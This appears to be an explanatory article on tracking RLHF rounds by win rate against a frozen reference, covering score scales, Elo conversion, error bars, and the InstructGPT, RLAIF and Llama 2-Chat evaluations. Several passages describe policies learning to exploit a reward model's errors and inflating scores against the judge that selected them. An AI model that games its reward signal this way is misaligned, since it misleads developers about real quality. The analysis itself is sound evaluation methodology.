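# Measuring progress across RLHF rounds by win rate against a fixed reference model

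## What a win rate against a frozen reference measures

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. It usually starts from a supervised model, which developers have already fine-tuned on example answers. This model generates two answers to each of many prompts, and human raters pick the better one. The developers then train a second model, the reward model, on those choices to give any answer a numerical score. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model, called the policy, to produce higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from the supervised model.

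Developers seldom stop after one pass of RLHF. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the method, explains that the first reward model learned from the initial model's answers, few of which deserved a high score, so it becomes unreliable on the kind of answers that training pushes the policy to produce. Developers therefore collect new preferences on the improved policy's answers, retrain the reward model and train the policy again. Each such cycle is called a round and produces a new version of the policy. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's account of its open chatbot, describes five versions, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5, with reward models that improved as Meta collected more preferences.

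After a few rounds, the developer wants to know whether the latest version is better than the one before, and by how much. The reward model's scores from different rounds are not on the same scale, so plotting the average reward by round does not reliably show this.

### Why reward scores do not carry over

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, the assumption that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

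P(answer 1 beats answer 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Scores of 2 and 1 give the first answer a 73% chance of winning, and so do scores of 102 and 101. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that the constant added to both scores can even differ from prompt to prompt without changing how well the reward model fits the preference data. The data don't determine a zero point, so the reward models of rounds three and four may have different ones for reasons unrelated to quality.

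Training can force a zero point on reward scores. Eisenstein and colleagues wanted to combine several reward models, so they added a small penalty that pulls the two scores in each training pair towards a sum of zero. This would not work for measuring progress across rounds, because the training pairs come from ever better versions of the policy, so the zero point would rise along with the quality it was supposed to measure.

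The unit of reward score is also unreliable. In principle Bradley-Terry fixes it, since a gap of 1 always means a 73% chance that a rater prefers the higher-scoring answer, but in practice it depends on how consistently raters choose, how long training runs and what the training objective rewards. For example, Meta's team changed the objective to push scores further apart for pairs that raters had marked as clearly different. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, retrained the reward model in every round from the same starting checkpoint with a new, randomly initialised output layer. Before comparing two reward models, they rescaled both to mean zero and variance one. Rescaling is a sensible way to check whether two reward models treat the same answers alike, but it can't track progress, because rescaling each round's scores on that round's answers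 makes every round average zero.

Even if every reward model scored answers on the same scale, each would still have its own errors. For each task and model size, Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models that differed only in their random seeds. On the two tasks with human preference data, the standard deviation of accuracy on held-out examples was less than one percentage point. Yet when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they picked different ones more than half the time. Training a policy against one of the reward models widened the disagreement. A high reward in round four may therefore mean that the policy has improved or that it has learned to exploit the fourth reward model's errors, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

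Scoring every version with one frozen reward model gives a single scale, but a reward model trained on first-round answers then has to score fifth-round answers unlike any in its training data. Developers started retraining the reward model because of this problem.

### The definition, and what has to stay frozen

The common substitute is to freeze a language model, such as the supervised model or an outside chatbot, and use it as the reference. The developer reports each new version's win rate, which is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers its answer to the reference's. The judge can be a human rater, a reward model or another language model.

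Eisenstein and colleagues computed a win rate with a larger reward model that they kept for evaluation. It was the fraction of prompts on which this reward model scored the trained policy's answer above the supervised model's. Any constant attached to the prompt appears in both scores and cancels, and stretching the scale doesn't change which answer scores higher. The win rate therefore doesn't depend on the reward model's zero point or unit, but the reward model's errors still affect it.

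Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, write the win rate as three nested averages:

win rate = average over prompts x, over the version's answers y to x, and over the reference's answers y₀ to x, of P(judge prefers y to y₀, given x)

The inner averages are needed because a language model samples its answers, so its answers to the same prompt vary. A test usually draws one answer from each side and records a win, a loss or a tie. If ties count as half a win, a version identical to the reference scores 50%, as long as the judge does not favour either position.

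The win rate depends on the prompts, the version being tested, the reference and the judge. For a change between rounds to reflect only the version, the other three must stay fixed, along with several settings that are easy to overlook.

- The prompts, including the mix. A version that wins 80% of writing prompts and 50% of coding prompts scores 65% on an even mix, and 74% on a mix with four writing prompts to each coding prompt.
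- The reference's answers. Generating them once and storing them removes one source of noise between rounds. It also protects against an outside chatbot that its owner updates under the same name.
- The sampling settings, above all temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into an answer. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works through a hypothetical true-or-false test on which the average score rises from two thirds to three quarters merely because the temperature drops to zero.
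- The judge. If it has to change (rating staff turn over, judge models go out of service), the new judge can go back over the stored answers of the older versions.
- The judging instructions, since a judge told to reward accuracy and a judge told to reward helpfulness can pick different winners.
- The order in which the judge sees the two answers. Language-model judges can favour a position. Eisenstein and colleagues ran theirs on both orders, eight times each, and took the majority verdict.
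- The tie rule. With 45 wins, 35 losses and 20 ties, the win rate is 55% if a tie counts as half a win, 56% if ties drop out and 45% if only outright wins count.

Temperature is the awkward item on the list because training can change which temperature suits a model. *Llama 2* reports that the best temperature shifted between versions, and that for an RLHF version it was between 1.2 and 1.3 when the team drew 10 to 100 answers and kept the top-scoring one. A single fixed temperature may therefore favour some rounds over others. The alternative is to test every version at its own best temperature, but the win rate then reflects both the version and its temperature tuning. Either policy is defensible if it is used for the whole series.

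### Converting a win rate to Elo points

Win rates do not add up. Going from 50% to 60% and going from 85% to 95% are both ten-point gains, but the second cuts the losses to a third of what they were. Bradley-Terry offers a scale on which differences do add. Solve the formula above for the gap in strength and the result is the logarithm of the odds of winning. The Elo system, which comes from chess, expresses the same quantity in units chosen so that 400 points mean odds of 10 to 1:

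Elo difference = 400 · log₁₀(w / (1 − w))

Here w is the win rate as a fraction. A win rate of 60% means odds of 1.5 to 1, and 400 times the logarithm of 1.5 is about 70 points. A win rate of 70% comes to 147 points and 90% to 382. (Near 100% the curve turns so steep that a handful of prompts can move the result by hundreds of points.)

The conversion can be used to predict the results of comparisons nobody has run. In Zhang and Ranganath's example, A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time. Under Bradley-Terry the odds multiply, so A should beat C about 78% of the time. Similarly, if one version wins 60% of the time against the reference and a later version wins 70%, they are 77 Elo points apart, and the later version should beat the earlier one about 61% of the time. These predictions depend on the Bradley-Terry assumption, which fails when preferences are circular, as when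 A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

Converting a win rate to Elo points is approximate because a test set pools prompts of different difficulty. Suppose that on half the prompts the reference's answer is already as good as an answer can be, so the new version wins 50%, and on the other half it wins 90%. The pooled win rate is 70%, which converts to 147 points. Converting the halves separately gives 0 and 382 points, which average 191. The results differ because the conversion is nonlinear. Elo points computed from a pooled win rate therefore only restate that win rate on that prompt set, and they will not carry over to a different mix of prompts.

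### Sampling error

A test set is a sample of the prompts that people might type, and a different sample would have given a different win rate. If each prompt counts as a win or a loss, Miller's formula for the standard error is √(w(1 − w)/n), where w is the win rate and n is the number of prompts. With 805 prompts, the size of the public benchmark AlpacaEval, and a win rate near 50%, the standard error is √(0.25/805) = 0.0176, or about 1.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is then about ±3.5 percentage points, or about ±24 Elo points at this win rate.

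That assumes the prompts are independent. When questions come in groups, such as several about one passage, the true error is larger. Miller found it up to three times larger on one reading-comprehension test. Reported error bars also tend to leave out some sources of error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Messing found the standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines 40 to 60% too small. If that shortfall applied here, the 1.8 points would really be between 3 and 4.4.

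Part of the noise comes from the choice of prompts and part from random sampling of the model's answers. In a 2026 lecture, *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, Lambert reports how much scores varied when developers of the open model Olmo 3 ran the same tests three times on each of 14 models. On AlpacaEval the standard deviation was 1.24 points. Only the sampled answers changed between runs, so this figure excludes noise from the choice of prompts. Averaging over several answers per prompt reduces the sampling noise, but reducing the noise from prompt choice requires more prompts.

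Wang (2025) observes in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that a training curve measured on the same questions throughout shows only the noise in the answers. Win rates on 805 frozen prompts can therefore rise smoothly from round to round even when part of the rise is specific to those prompts.

### Comparing two rounds prompt by prompt

Suppose round three scored 50% against the reference and round four scored 54% on the same 805 prompts. The usual method for independent samples combines the two standard errors into √(1.76² + 1.76²) = 2.5 points. The four-point gain is then 1.6 standard errors, below the conventional significance threshold of about 2.

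The samples are not independent, though. Both versions answered the same prompts and faced the same stored reference answers, and where the reference's answer is poor both will tend to win. Miller's advice is to take the difference on each prompt first and compute the standard error of those differences, which removes whatever the two versions have in common:

SE(difference) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 · SE_A · SE_B · correlation)

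If the per-prompt results have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error falls from 2.5 points to 1.8, and the same four-point gain becomes 2.3 standard errors. A correlation of 0.5 is a reasonable guess. Wang compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and found that on many tests the paired difference has about the same variance as one model's score, as it would if the correlation were 0.5.

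Counting prompts shows the same thing. With that correlation, the two versions get the same result on about 603 of the 805 prompts, which therefore don't help show which version is better. On the remaining 202, round four might win 117 and round three 85. A fair coin tossed 202 times gives a split at least that uneven, in either direction, only about 3% of the time.

Successive rounds often produce similar models, and pairing may help more when comparing them. Wang explains that two versions can be very similar while both differ greatly from the reference, in which case the error bar on each win rate is a poor guide to the uncertainty in the gap between them. One of Wang's examples compares two training runs from the same checkpoint on a coding test of 500 problems. The unpaired analysis could not distinguish them. With pairing, the gap was 1.7 standard errors, and also averaging over five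 consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5. A developer can do these analyses only if they have archived the result on every prompt, not just the overall win rates.

### The argument that win rate is the right measure

Zhang and Ranganath claim that preference data alone can justify only one way of evaluating a model, which is by its win rate. This goes much further than the case made so far, that the win rate is a workaround for reward scores that can't be compared directly.

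They begin with preference data, in which each example has a prompt, two answers and a label for the preferred one. An evaluation takes a model, a set of prompts, a judge and an opponent (which they call the anchor), and returns a number. They require two things of it. First, with one prompt and one fixed answer on each side, the number must go up when the judge's probability of preferring the model's answer goes up. Second, everything must count in proportion to how often it occurs. If a model behaves like model 1 30% of the time and like model 2 the other 70%, its score must be 30% of model 1's score plus 70% of model 2's. The same must hold for mixtures of prompts and mixtures of opponents.

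The proof starts by breaking any test on a finite set of prompts and answers into its simplest cases. The first condition fixes the score of each case, and the second requires adding the scores weighted by frequency. The result is the average in the definition above, except that we can still apply an increasing function to the judge's probability before averaging. Average reward is related to the win rate in this way, but only if Bradley-Terry holds. Accuracy at ranking a stored set of answer pairs fails the second condition, since the model might almost never write the answers in the set.

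The theorem depends mostly on the second condition, which is open to dispute. It counts an answer that appears once in a thousand times as a thousandth of the score, however bad that answer is. A developer who fears rare disasters has reason to reject proportional counting, and with it the theorem's conclusion. The theorem also takes the judge as given, so a biased judge still yields a win rate that is well-founded by that judge's standards.

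The argument includes almost nothing about how to choose the opponent. The user specifies this opponent, or anchor, and Zhang and Ranganath even allow it to be a second model that trains at the same time. They do prove that, under Bradley-Terry, a single policy maximises the win rate against every possible opponent. Without that assumption, the best policy against one opponent need not be the best against another.

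The result applies only to the optimum, which no round of training reaches. Changing the reference can reverse the ranking of imperfect versions, even if every comparison follows the Bradley-Terry model. For example, a steady version might give answers that all have strength 0, while an erratic one gives answers of strength +3 half the time and −3 the other half. Against a weak reference of strength −2, the steady version wins 88% of comparisons and the erratic one 63%. Against a strong reference of strength +2, the steady version wins 12% and the erratic one 37%, because only the erratic version's good answers have a real chance of winning. A developer who went from the steady version to the erratic one in one round would report a 25-point fall with the weak reference or a 25-point rise with the strong one.

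## The supervised model as reference in InstructGPT

OpenAI used a supervised model as the reference when it evaluated InstructGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3 that it had trained by RLHF to follow instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, chart how often human raters preferred each model's answers to those of one supervised model with 175 billion parameters. (Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and their count is the usual measure of a model's size.)

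### The raters, the prompts and the models

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, selecting them with a screening test. They wrote example answers for the supervised model, ranked answers for the reward model and later judged the finished models. Most prompts were requests that customers had typed into OpenAI's Playground, a web page for trying out its models. The test set held 3,196 prompts, all from customers whose prompts OpenAI had kept out of training. These customers contributed fewer than two prompts each on average, so the grouping of related prompts that Miller warns about should matter little.

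The models came in three sizes, with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, and each size came in five kinds:

- plain GPT-3, with no training on instructions
- GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt, a fixed passage of examples placed before each request to get the model to follow instructions
- the supervised model
- a policy trained by RLHF
- a policy trained by RLHF with some of GPT-3's original training text mixed in, which limits the loss of ability on standard tests. This is the kind that the paper calls InstructGPT.

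Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the reference 73.4% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of ±2 percentage points. Plain GPT-3 scored lowest, followed by GPT-3 with the few-shot prompt, then the supervised models, then the two kinds of RLHF policy, which scored about the same as each other.

The raters who judged the final models had also supplied the training data, so the policies might have learned only that group's tastes. To check this, OpenAI hired a second group who had produced no training data, and their preferences were similar. The instructions also changed, from putting helpfulness first when raters labelled the training data to putting truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. So the win rate measured something slightly different from what the reward model had learned to predict.

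OpenAI's rating tool encouraged ties between answers of similar quality, but the paper does not state how ties count towards the win rate. Comparing the 73.4% with another developer's win rate is therefore risky.

### Sizes and methods instead of rounds

The chart compares model sizes and training methods, not progress across rounds. Ouyang and colleagues explain that a round of RLHF "can be iterated continuously", but most of their comparison data came from supervised models and only some from RLHF policies. They used a single reward model with 6 billion parameters to train the RLHF policies of every size. InstructGPT has no series of successive versions like the five of Llama 2-Chat.

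OpenAI had only one reward model, so all its reward scores were on the same scale. It could have compared models by those scores, but the RLHF policies had been trained to maximise them, so human preference was a more independent test. OpenAI did use the reward model for smaller decisions. The supervised model it used as the reference was the one with the highest reward score among several candidates. It chose GPT-3's few-shot prompt the same way, after two researchers had each spent an hour looking for a good one.

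Because the reference was the same for every model, models of very different sizes could be compared on one axis. The paper's best-known claim is that raters preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the plain 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The chart supports this indirectly, because the small model has a higher win rate against the supervised model than GPT-3 does. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) concludes from the same results that prompting GPT-3 helped more than making it 130 times larger.

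### One model with several scores

Ouyang and colleagues also report that, in direct comparisons, the largest InstructGPT beat plain GPT-3 85% of the time (±3 points) and GPT-3 with the few-shot prompt 71% of the time (±4). These win rates convert to 301 and 156 Elo points, and the 73.4% against the supervised model converts to 176. All three comparisons used the same InstructGPT model. The two GPT-3 opponents also had identical parameters, so the 14-point difference between the GPT-3 win rates came from the text placed before the opponent's prompt.

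InstructGPT's win rate against few-shot GPT-3 is lower than expected. The chart puts few-shot GPT-3 below the supervised model, so InstructGPT should have beaten it more often than the 73.4% of the time it beat the supervised model. The confidence interval reaches 75%, so chance may explain the discrepancy, but a reader with only the two win rates might conclude that few-shot GPT-3 was the stronger opponent.

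Two more comparisons test whether win rates against a reference predict direct results. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on FLAN and on T0, two collections of public language tasks rewritten as instructions. Against the supervised model, the FLAN version won 29.8% of the time and the T0 version 26.8%, each ±2 points. If the Bradley-Terry model held, InstructGPT would beat them 87% and 88% of the time. In direct comparisons it won 78% and 79%, each ±4 points. Win rates against the reference gave the right order but overstated InstructGPT's lead by about 100 Elo points, and sampling error alone is unlikely to explain this.

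Disagreement among raters may be part of the explanation. OpenAI's training raters agreed with each other on only about 73% of comparisons. If a fifth of all comparisons were coin tosses regardless of the models involved, no model could win more than 90% of the time, and multiplying the odds would predict win rates that the raters could never produce. The unstated rule for ties could also contribute. Whatever the cause, comparing two models through the reference is less reliable when they are far apart.

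### Why developers choose the supervised model

OpenAI chose this reference because its performance was "near the middle of the pack". Win rates distinguish models best when they are close to 50%. An improvement of 50 Elo points raises a win rate from 50% to 57%, but from 85% to only 88%. With a reference in the middle, the same chart could show how much worse GPT-3 was than the reference and how much better InstructGPT was.

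For a developer who trains in rounds, the main appeal of the supervised model as a reference is that the policy starts as a copy of it. The win rate therefore starts near 50%, and any later gain comes from RLHF. A win rate against an outside chatbot would also reflect differences in size, knowledge and training data.

InstructGPT only approximates this arrangement. Its reference was trained for 16 passes through the example answers. The RLHF policies started from separate supervised models, which were trained for two passes with a 10% mix of GPT-3's original training text. The smaller policies also started from supervised models of their own size, while the reference has 175 billion parameters. The gap between 50% and 73.4% therefore includes any difference between the reference and the supervised model from which the policy started. A developer could get a cleaner measurement by freezing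 the exact model from which reinforcement learning starts and checking that its win rate against itself is 50%.

The developer also controls the supervised model. Stored answers are enough while the test prompts stay the same, but new prompts need new answers from the same reference. A developer who has kept the supervised model can generate them years later, which may be impossible with a hosted model. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, warn that others may not be able to reproduce their work exactly because the PaLM 2 models on Google's cloud service can change.

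A win rate against a developer's own supervised model does not measure how a chatbot compares with competitors' chatbots. If the supervised model is poor, the chatbot can have a high win rate after one round and still be worse than a competitor's. OpenAI partly addressed this by testing the FLAN and T0 versions against the same reference, but it had trained both of them itself. Meta instead compared Llama 2-Chat with a competitor's model, ChatGPT.

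The win rate against the supervised model also rises more slowly in later rounds, as it approaches 100%. If each round adds 100 Elo points, the first five versions beat the supervised model 64%, 76%, 85%, 91% and 95% of the time. Each version beats the previous one by the same margin, but the gain in win rate shrinks from 14 points in the first round to 4 in the fifth.

### A direct check with human and AI feedback

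Two policies with the same win rate against a reference can differ in quality. They might win on different prompts, or one might be slightly better than the other on nearly every prompt without beating the reference more often. Lee and colleagues at Google compared two such policies directly.

"RLAIF vs. RLHF" tested whether a language model could replace human raters as the source of training preferences, which is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Two policies started from the same small PaLM 2 supervised model. One trained with a reward model based on human preferences, the other with a reward model based on the preferences of a larger PaLM 2 model. Human raters then ranked answers from both policies and the supervised model, with no ties allowed. In the 2024 conference version of the paper, the policy trained on AI feedback beat the supervised model 71% of the time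 at summarising Reddit posts, and the policy trained on human feedback beat it 73% of the time. In helpful dialogue the figures were 63% and 64%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

Head to head, the policy trained on AI feedback won 50% of the time on summaries and 52% on dialogue. Neither result differed significantly from 50%, so the direct comparison agreed with the comparison through the reference.

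Both results came from the same rankings, with three raters for each set of answers, so this was not an independent replication. Any bias that these raters shared could have affected both. But the arithmetic did not guarantee that the results would agree. Win rates of 71% and 73% against the supervised model are compatible with any head-to-head result from 0% to 98%. At 0%, every rater would place the AI-feedback summary below the human-feedback one, even though the two beat the supervised model almost equally often. The rankings showed instead that these raters did not prefer either policy on these tasks, as the similar scores had suggested.

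Both kinds of result also occur among other pairs of policies in the paper. The predictions in the table come from applying the Bradley-Terry formula to the win rates that Lee and colleagues report.

| First policy and second policy | Win rates against the supervised model | Predicted win rate of first over second | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI feedback and human feedback, summaries | 71% and 73% | 48% | 50% |
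| AI feedback and human feedback, dialogue | 63% and 64% | 49% | 52% |
| Both kinds of feedback and human feedback only, summaries | 71% and 74% | 46% | 48% |
| AI scores used directly and AI preferences used through a reward model, summaries | 74% and 68% | 57% | 60% |
| AI feedback with detailed and with basic labelling instructions, summaries | 67% and 63% | 54% | 59% |

All the measured results are within five points of the prediction, much closer than in the FLAN and T0 comparisons, where the models were further apart. Some of the remaining differences could be chance, since the raters saw only about 2,000 sets of answers across all the experiments. The last pair shows why a direct test is still worth running. A developer might dismiss the gap between 67% and 63% against the reference as noise, but when raters compared the two policies directly, they chose the first 59% of the time,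 which was significantly different from 50%.

Answer length also distorts the direct comparison less. Summaries from the two trained policies averaged 164 and 161 characters, against 132 for the supervised model, and raters often favour longer summaries. Lee and colleagues used a regression to estimate the win rates if both summaries had been equally long. The win rates against the supervised model fell from 71% and 73% to 59% and 61%, which removed more than half of the policies' lead in Elo points. The head-to-head result moved only from 50% to 47%, so the two policies were still about equally good.

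The team also used the reference to choose the final version of each policy. For each one, it took four promising checkpoints from the training run, had a language model estimate their win rates against the supervised model, and read about a dozen answers before choosing one. This selection can raise a policy's score against that particular reference. Human raters and fresh prompts in the final test reduce this risk but do not remove it, because the opponent is still the supervised model.

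*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the statistics behind the method, cites Lee and colleagues to support its conclusion that AI feedback can match human feedback on summarisation and dialogue. It adds that bias or overconfidence in the AI judge can distort what the policy learns. Lee and colleagues used human raters for the final comparisons, so a bias in the AI judge could have affected the policy's answers but not how the raters scored them.

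For a third task, avoiding harmful answers, the team dropped the win rate because many answers were equally safe and raters could not sensibly rank them. Raters instead marked each answer as harmless or harmful. The supervised model's answers were harmless 64% of the time, compared with 76% for the policy trained on human feedback and 88% for the policy trained on AI feedback.

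## Llama 2-Chat measured against ChatGPT

Meta used ChatGPT as the reference when it tracked Llama 2-Chat's progress in 2023. *Llama 2* plots the win rate of successive versions against ChatGPT, from the supervised versions to the fifth round of RLHF. Meta also had human raters judge the finished chatbot against ChatGPT, so we can compare the last point on the plot with their ratings.

### Five rounds of training

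Meta began supervised training with public collections of instructions and answers, then got better results from a smaller number of its own carefully written examples. It stopped collecting these at 27,540. The team compared 180 of the human-written answers with answers from the supervised model and found that the model's were often as good, which suggested that annotators' time was better spent choosing between answers to record their preferences.

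Meta collected 1.4 million preference comparisons in 14 weekly batches. The first batch had about 5,600 comparisons and the last about 249,000. Annotators wrote a prompt, read answers from two variants of the model, and marked which was better and by how much. Meta collected helpfulness and safety comparisons separately, trained a reward model for each, and retrained both models as more batches arrived.

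Until V4, Meta trained only by rejection sampling. The most recent version of the model generated several answers to each prompt, the best reward model at the time scored them, and Meta fine-tuned on the top-scoring answer. After V4, Meta added proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF, which keeps updating the model on newly scored answers. PPO started from the model produced by rejection sampling. Meta used rejection sampling only with the 70-billion-parameter model and fine-tuned the smaller models on that model's selected answers.

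Meta asked annotators to start with simple prompts and move on to harder ones, and reward scores on each batch's prompts fell over time. Annotators also marked more and more pairs of answers as nearly equal, because both answers came from better models. A developer who tracked the average score on each week's new prompts would have seen it fall while the chatbot was improving.

### One curve with two judges

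Meta's chart uses a validation set of 1,586 safety prompts and 584 helpfulness prompts. Its two panels use different judges. In the first, Meta's own reward models compare each version's answers with ChatGPT's. By this measure, Llama 2-Chat's win rate was above 50% on both safety and helpfulness after V3.

Meta recognised that its reward models might favour its own chatbot, so the second panel uses GPT-4, a more capable OpenAI model, as the judge. The team randomly swapped the order of the two answers. Llama 2-Chat's lead was smaller with this judge, but the latest version still won more than 60% of the time.

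Sampling error alone can't explain a 60% win rate on this many prompts. For a win rate near 50%, the 95% confidence interval is about ±4 percentage points on the helpfulness prompts and ±2.5 on the safety prompts. Smaller differences between successive versions are harder to interpret, particularly on helpfulness, unless the developer compares the versions prompt by prompt.

### Why Meta's reward models favour Llama 2-Chat

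Rejection sampling selects answers to which the reward model gives high scores, including answers that it scores too highly. Suppose that Llama 2-Chat and ChatGPT write equally good answers and that the reward model's scores for them have the same distribution. Meta draws four answers from Llama 2-Chat and keeps the one with the highest score. If the same reward model then compares this answer with a single answer from ChatGPT, Llama 2-Chat wins 80% of the time, because each of the five answers is equally likely to have the top score.

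This is true even if the scores are pure noise, in which case a perfect judge would put the win rate at 50%. If quality and noise are both normally distributed and each account for half the variance in the scores, a perfect judge would put it at about 71%. The extra nine points come from using the same reward model to both select and judge the answers.

Llama 2-Chat was trained on answers selected as the best of four, but its answers in the real test are not selected this way. Of the reward model's errors, training mostly passes on those that follow a pattern. If a reward model overrates cheerful openings, for example, the selected answers will contain more of them, and the next version will learn to write them. ChatGPT was never trained against Meta's reward models, so it could not have learned what they overrate.

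Meta also used the latest reward model to choose between the several candidates it trained in each round, and reserved human evaluation for major versions. The candidate with the highest score is likely to be one that the reward model scored too high, and the same reward model will repeat its errors when it compares that candidate with ChatGPT.

Even a reward model without errors would favour Llama 2-Chat, because it would reproduce the preferences of annotators who followed Meta's guidelines, while OpenAI trained ChatGPT to follow different ones. Meta similarly warns that the content standards in its human safety evaluation were probably biased towards Llama 2-Chat.

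These biases can make the curve steeper as well as higher. The paper does not state which round's reward models produced the first panel. If the final ones scored every version, later versions had been trained against reward models more similar to the judge than earlier versions had. Their advantage would then grow from round to round, and some of the apparent progress would be the policy getting closer to what the judge scores highly.

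GPT-4 had no part in training Llama 2-Chat, so it avoids most of these problems, but it agrees with Meta's annotators less often than Meta's reward models do. On held-out helpfulness comparisons, GPT-4 picked the annotators' preferred answer 58.6% of the time, compared with 63.2% for Meta's helpfulness reward model. On safety comparisons, GPT-4 did so 58.1% of the time, compared with 64.5% for Meta's safety reward model. Random guessing would get 50%. The pairs were difficult because both answers came from versions of Llama 2-Chat.

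A noisier judge pulls every win rate towards 50%. The smaller lead under GPT-4 may therefore be partly due to noise, so the difference between the two panels doesn't measure the reward models' bias alone. GPT-4's preferences may also resemble ChatGPT's, since OpenAI made both. However, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reports that average win rates from language-model judges closely match those from humans. A noisy judge could still produce this match, because disagreements on single prompts can cancel out in an average.

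### The human evaluation

For the human evaluation, Meta compared Llama 2-Chat with the gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 version of ChatGPT. The test had 1,917 single-turn prompts and 2,256 prompts that included earlier turns of a conversation. Annotators had written those conversations with ChatGPT, Llama 2-Chat, or a mixture of the two, so that neither chatbot had the advantage of continuing only its own conversations. Three raters compared each pair of answers, shown in random order, on a seven-point scale with "about the same" in the middle.

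The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat won 36% of the comparisons and tied 31.5%, which leaves 32.5% losses. The tie rule determines what win rate this becomes:

| Tie rule | Calculation | Win rate | Elo points relative to ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only outright wins count | 36 | 36% | −100 |
| A tie counts as half a win | 36 + 31.5/2 | 51.75% | +12 |
| Ties drop out | 36/(36 + 32.5) | 52.6% | +18 |

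Llama 2-Chat won more often than it lost, although the first row makes it look much weaker than ChatGPT. The other two rows show a small lead. If we treat each prompt as an independent result, the 95% confidence interval around 51.75% is about ±1.3 points, so the lead is probably real for these prompts and raters. Meta describes the model as "competitive with ChatGPT".

GPT-4's figure of more than 60% corresponds to a lead of at least 70 Elo points, several times the lead in the human evaluation. GPT-4 may have overrated Llama 2-Chat, but the two evaluations also used different prompts. GPT-4 judged answers to the validation prompts, while the human raters judged answers to a separate set. The tie rule may also have differed, since Meta dropped ties from another chart in the same paper that used GPT-4 as judge. To isolate the effect of the judge, Meta would have had to give GPT-4 and the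 human raters the same pairs of answers and count ties the same way.

Safety is even harder to compare because there is no human win rate to set beside the safety half of the curve. In the human safety evaluation, raters marked each answer for violations instead of choosing between two, and Meta reported the percentage of answers that broke its rules.

### How reliable the human result is

Human raters often disagreed about which answer was more helpful. Meta measured their agreement with Gwet's AC2, a statistic that corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when raters always agree. The score ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 depending on which models were compared. It was near the bottom of that range for the comparison with ChatGPT, as expected for two chatbots of about equal quality, and higher when one model was clearly better. An earlier trial with five raters per pair instead of three had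 not changed the results much.

The choice of prompts is a bigger problem. Meta lists the lack of coding and reasoning prompts as a limitation, though the set may have included a few reasoning prompts, since one of the paper's samples is a percentage problem about jelly beans under the heading "Reasoning". Coding was a known weakness of Llama 2. Before any chatbot training, the 70-billion-parameter model solved 29.9% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, while GPT-3.5, the model family behind this version of ChatGPT, solved 48.1%.

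Adding a small share of coding prompts could have changed the outcome. Suppose Llama 2-Chat had scored 30% against ChatGPT on such prompts, counting ties as half wins. If they had made up 8% of the test, its overall score would have fallen from 51.75% to 50%, and any larger share would have put ChatGPT ahead.

A win also doesn't always mean a more accurate answer. Llama 2-Chat did better than ChatGPT on factual questions, but Meta found cases where both answers were correct and raters preferred Llama 2-Chat's style. Meta warns that these results don't show how often either chatbot makes things up. Meta also checked whether length affected the results by grouping them by the total number of words in the prompt and answers, and found no trend. This doesn't test whether raters favoured the longer of two answers, because two equally long answers can have the same total as a long one and a short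 one.

### The text placed before ChatGPT's prompts

When an outside chatbot is the reference, the developer has to decide how to run it. Meta began every request to Llama 2-Chat with a system prompt, a block of general instructions that asked for helpful, honest and safe answers. OpenAI had not provided a system prompt for ChatGPT, so Meta gave it the same one.

Meta then repeated the human evaluation without a system prompt for ChatGPT. Llama 2-Chat's share of outright wins rose from 36% to 44%, and on single-turn prompts it rose from 36% to nearly 49%. Neither chatbot had been trained further, so a developer who made this change between two rounds of RLHF could easily mistake the higher win rate for an improvement from training.

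It isn't obvious which setting is fairer. One gives both chatbots the same instructions, but Meta wrote them for its own chatbot, and most ChatGPT users would not have typed them. Either setting works for tracking progress if it stays the same throughout. The choice matters more for a claim that one chatbot is as good as another, because the eight-point difference between the settings is larger than the lead Meta reported.

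### How the test procedure creates ties

The number of ties depends on the procedure as well as on the answers. *TencentLLMEval* (2023), a comparison of 11 chatbots, had GPT-4 judge each pair of answers twice, once in each order, and counted conflicting verdicts as a tie. Meta instead showed GPT-4 the answers in a random order. A judge that always picks the first of two similar answers would produce ties under Tencent's procedure and a mixture of wins and losses under Meta's.

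Suppose GPT-4 compares answers to 100 prompts. It picks the new version's answer on 40 and the reference's on 20, whatever the order, and picks whichever answer comes first on the other 40. Random ordering splits those 40 evenly, which gives 60 wins and 40 losses, or a win rate of 60%. Tencent's procedure gives 40 wins, 40 ties and 20 losses. The win rate is then 60% if a tie counts as half a win, 67% if ties are excluded and 40% if only outright wins count, although the answers and the judge are the same in every case.

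Some scores also give certain verdicts extra weight. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), which describes a public platform where users vote between chatbots, includes a smaller test that uses the same gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 as the reference for every model. GPT-4-Turbo compares the answers to 350 prompts in both orders. A tie counts as half a win, and a win or loss that the judge labels significant counts three times. If 10 of the 40 wins in the example were significant and none of the losses were, the score would be 67% instead of 60%. This weighted score is not a share of prompts, so comparing it with an ordinary win rate would be misleading.

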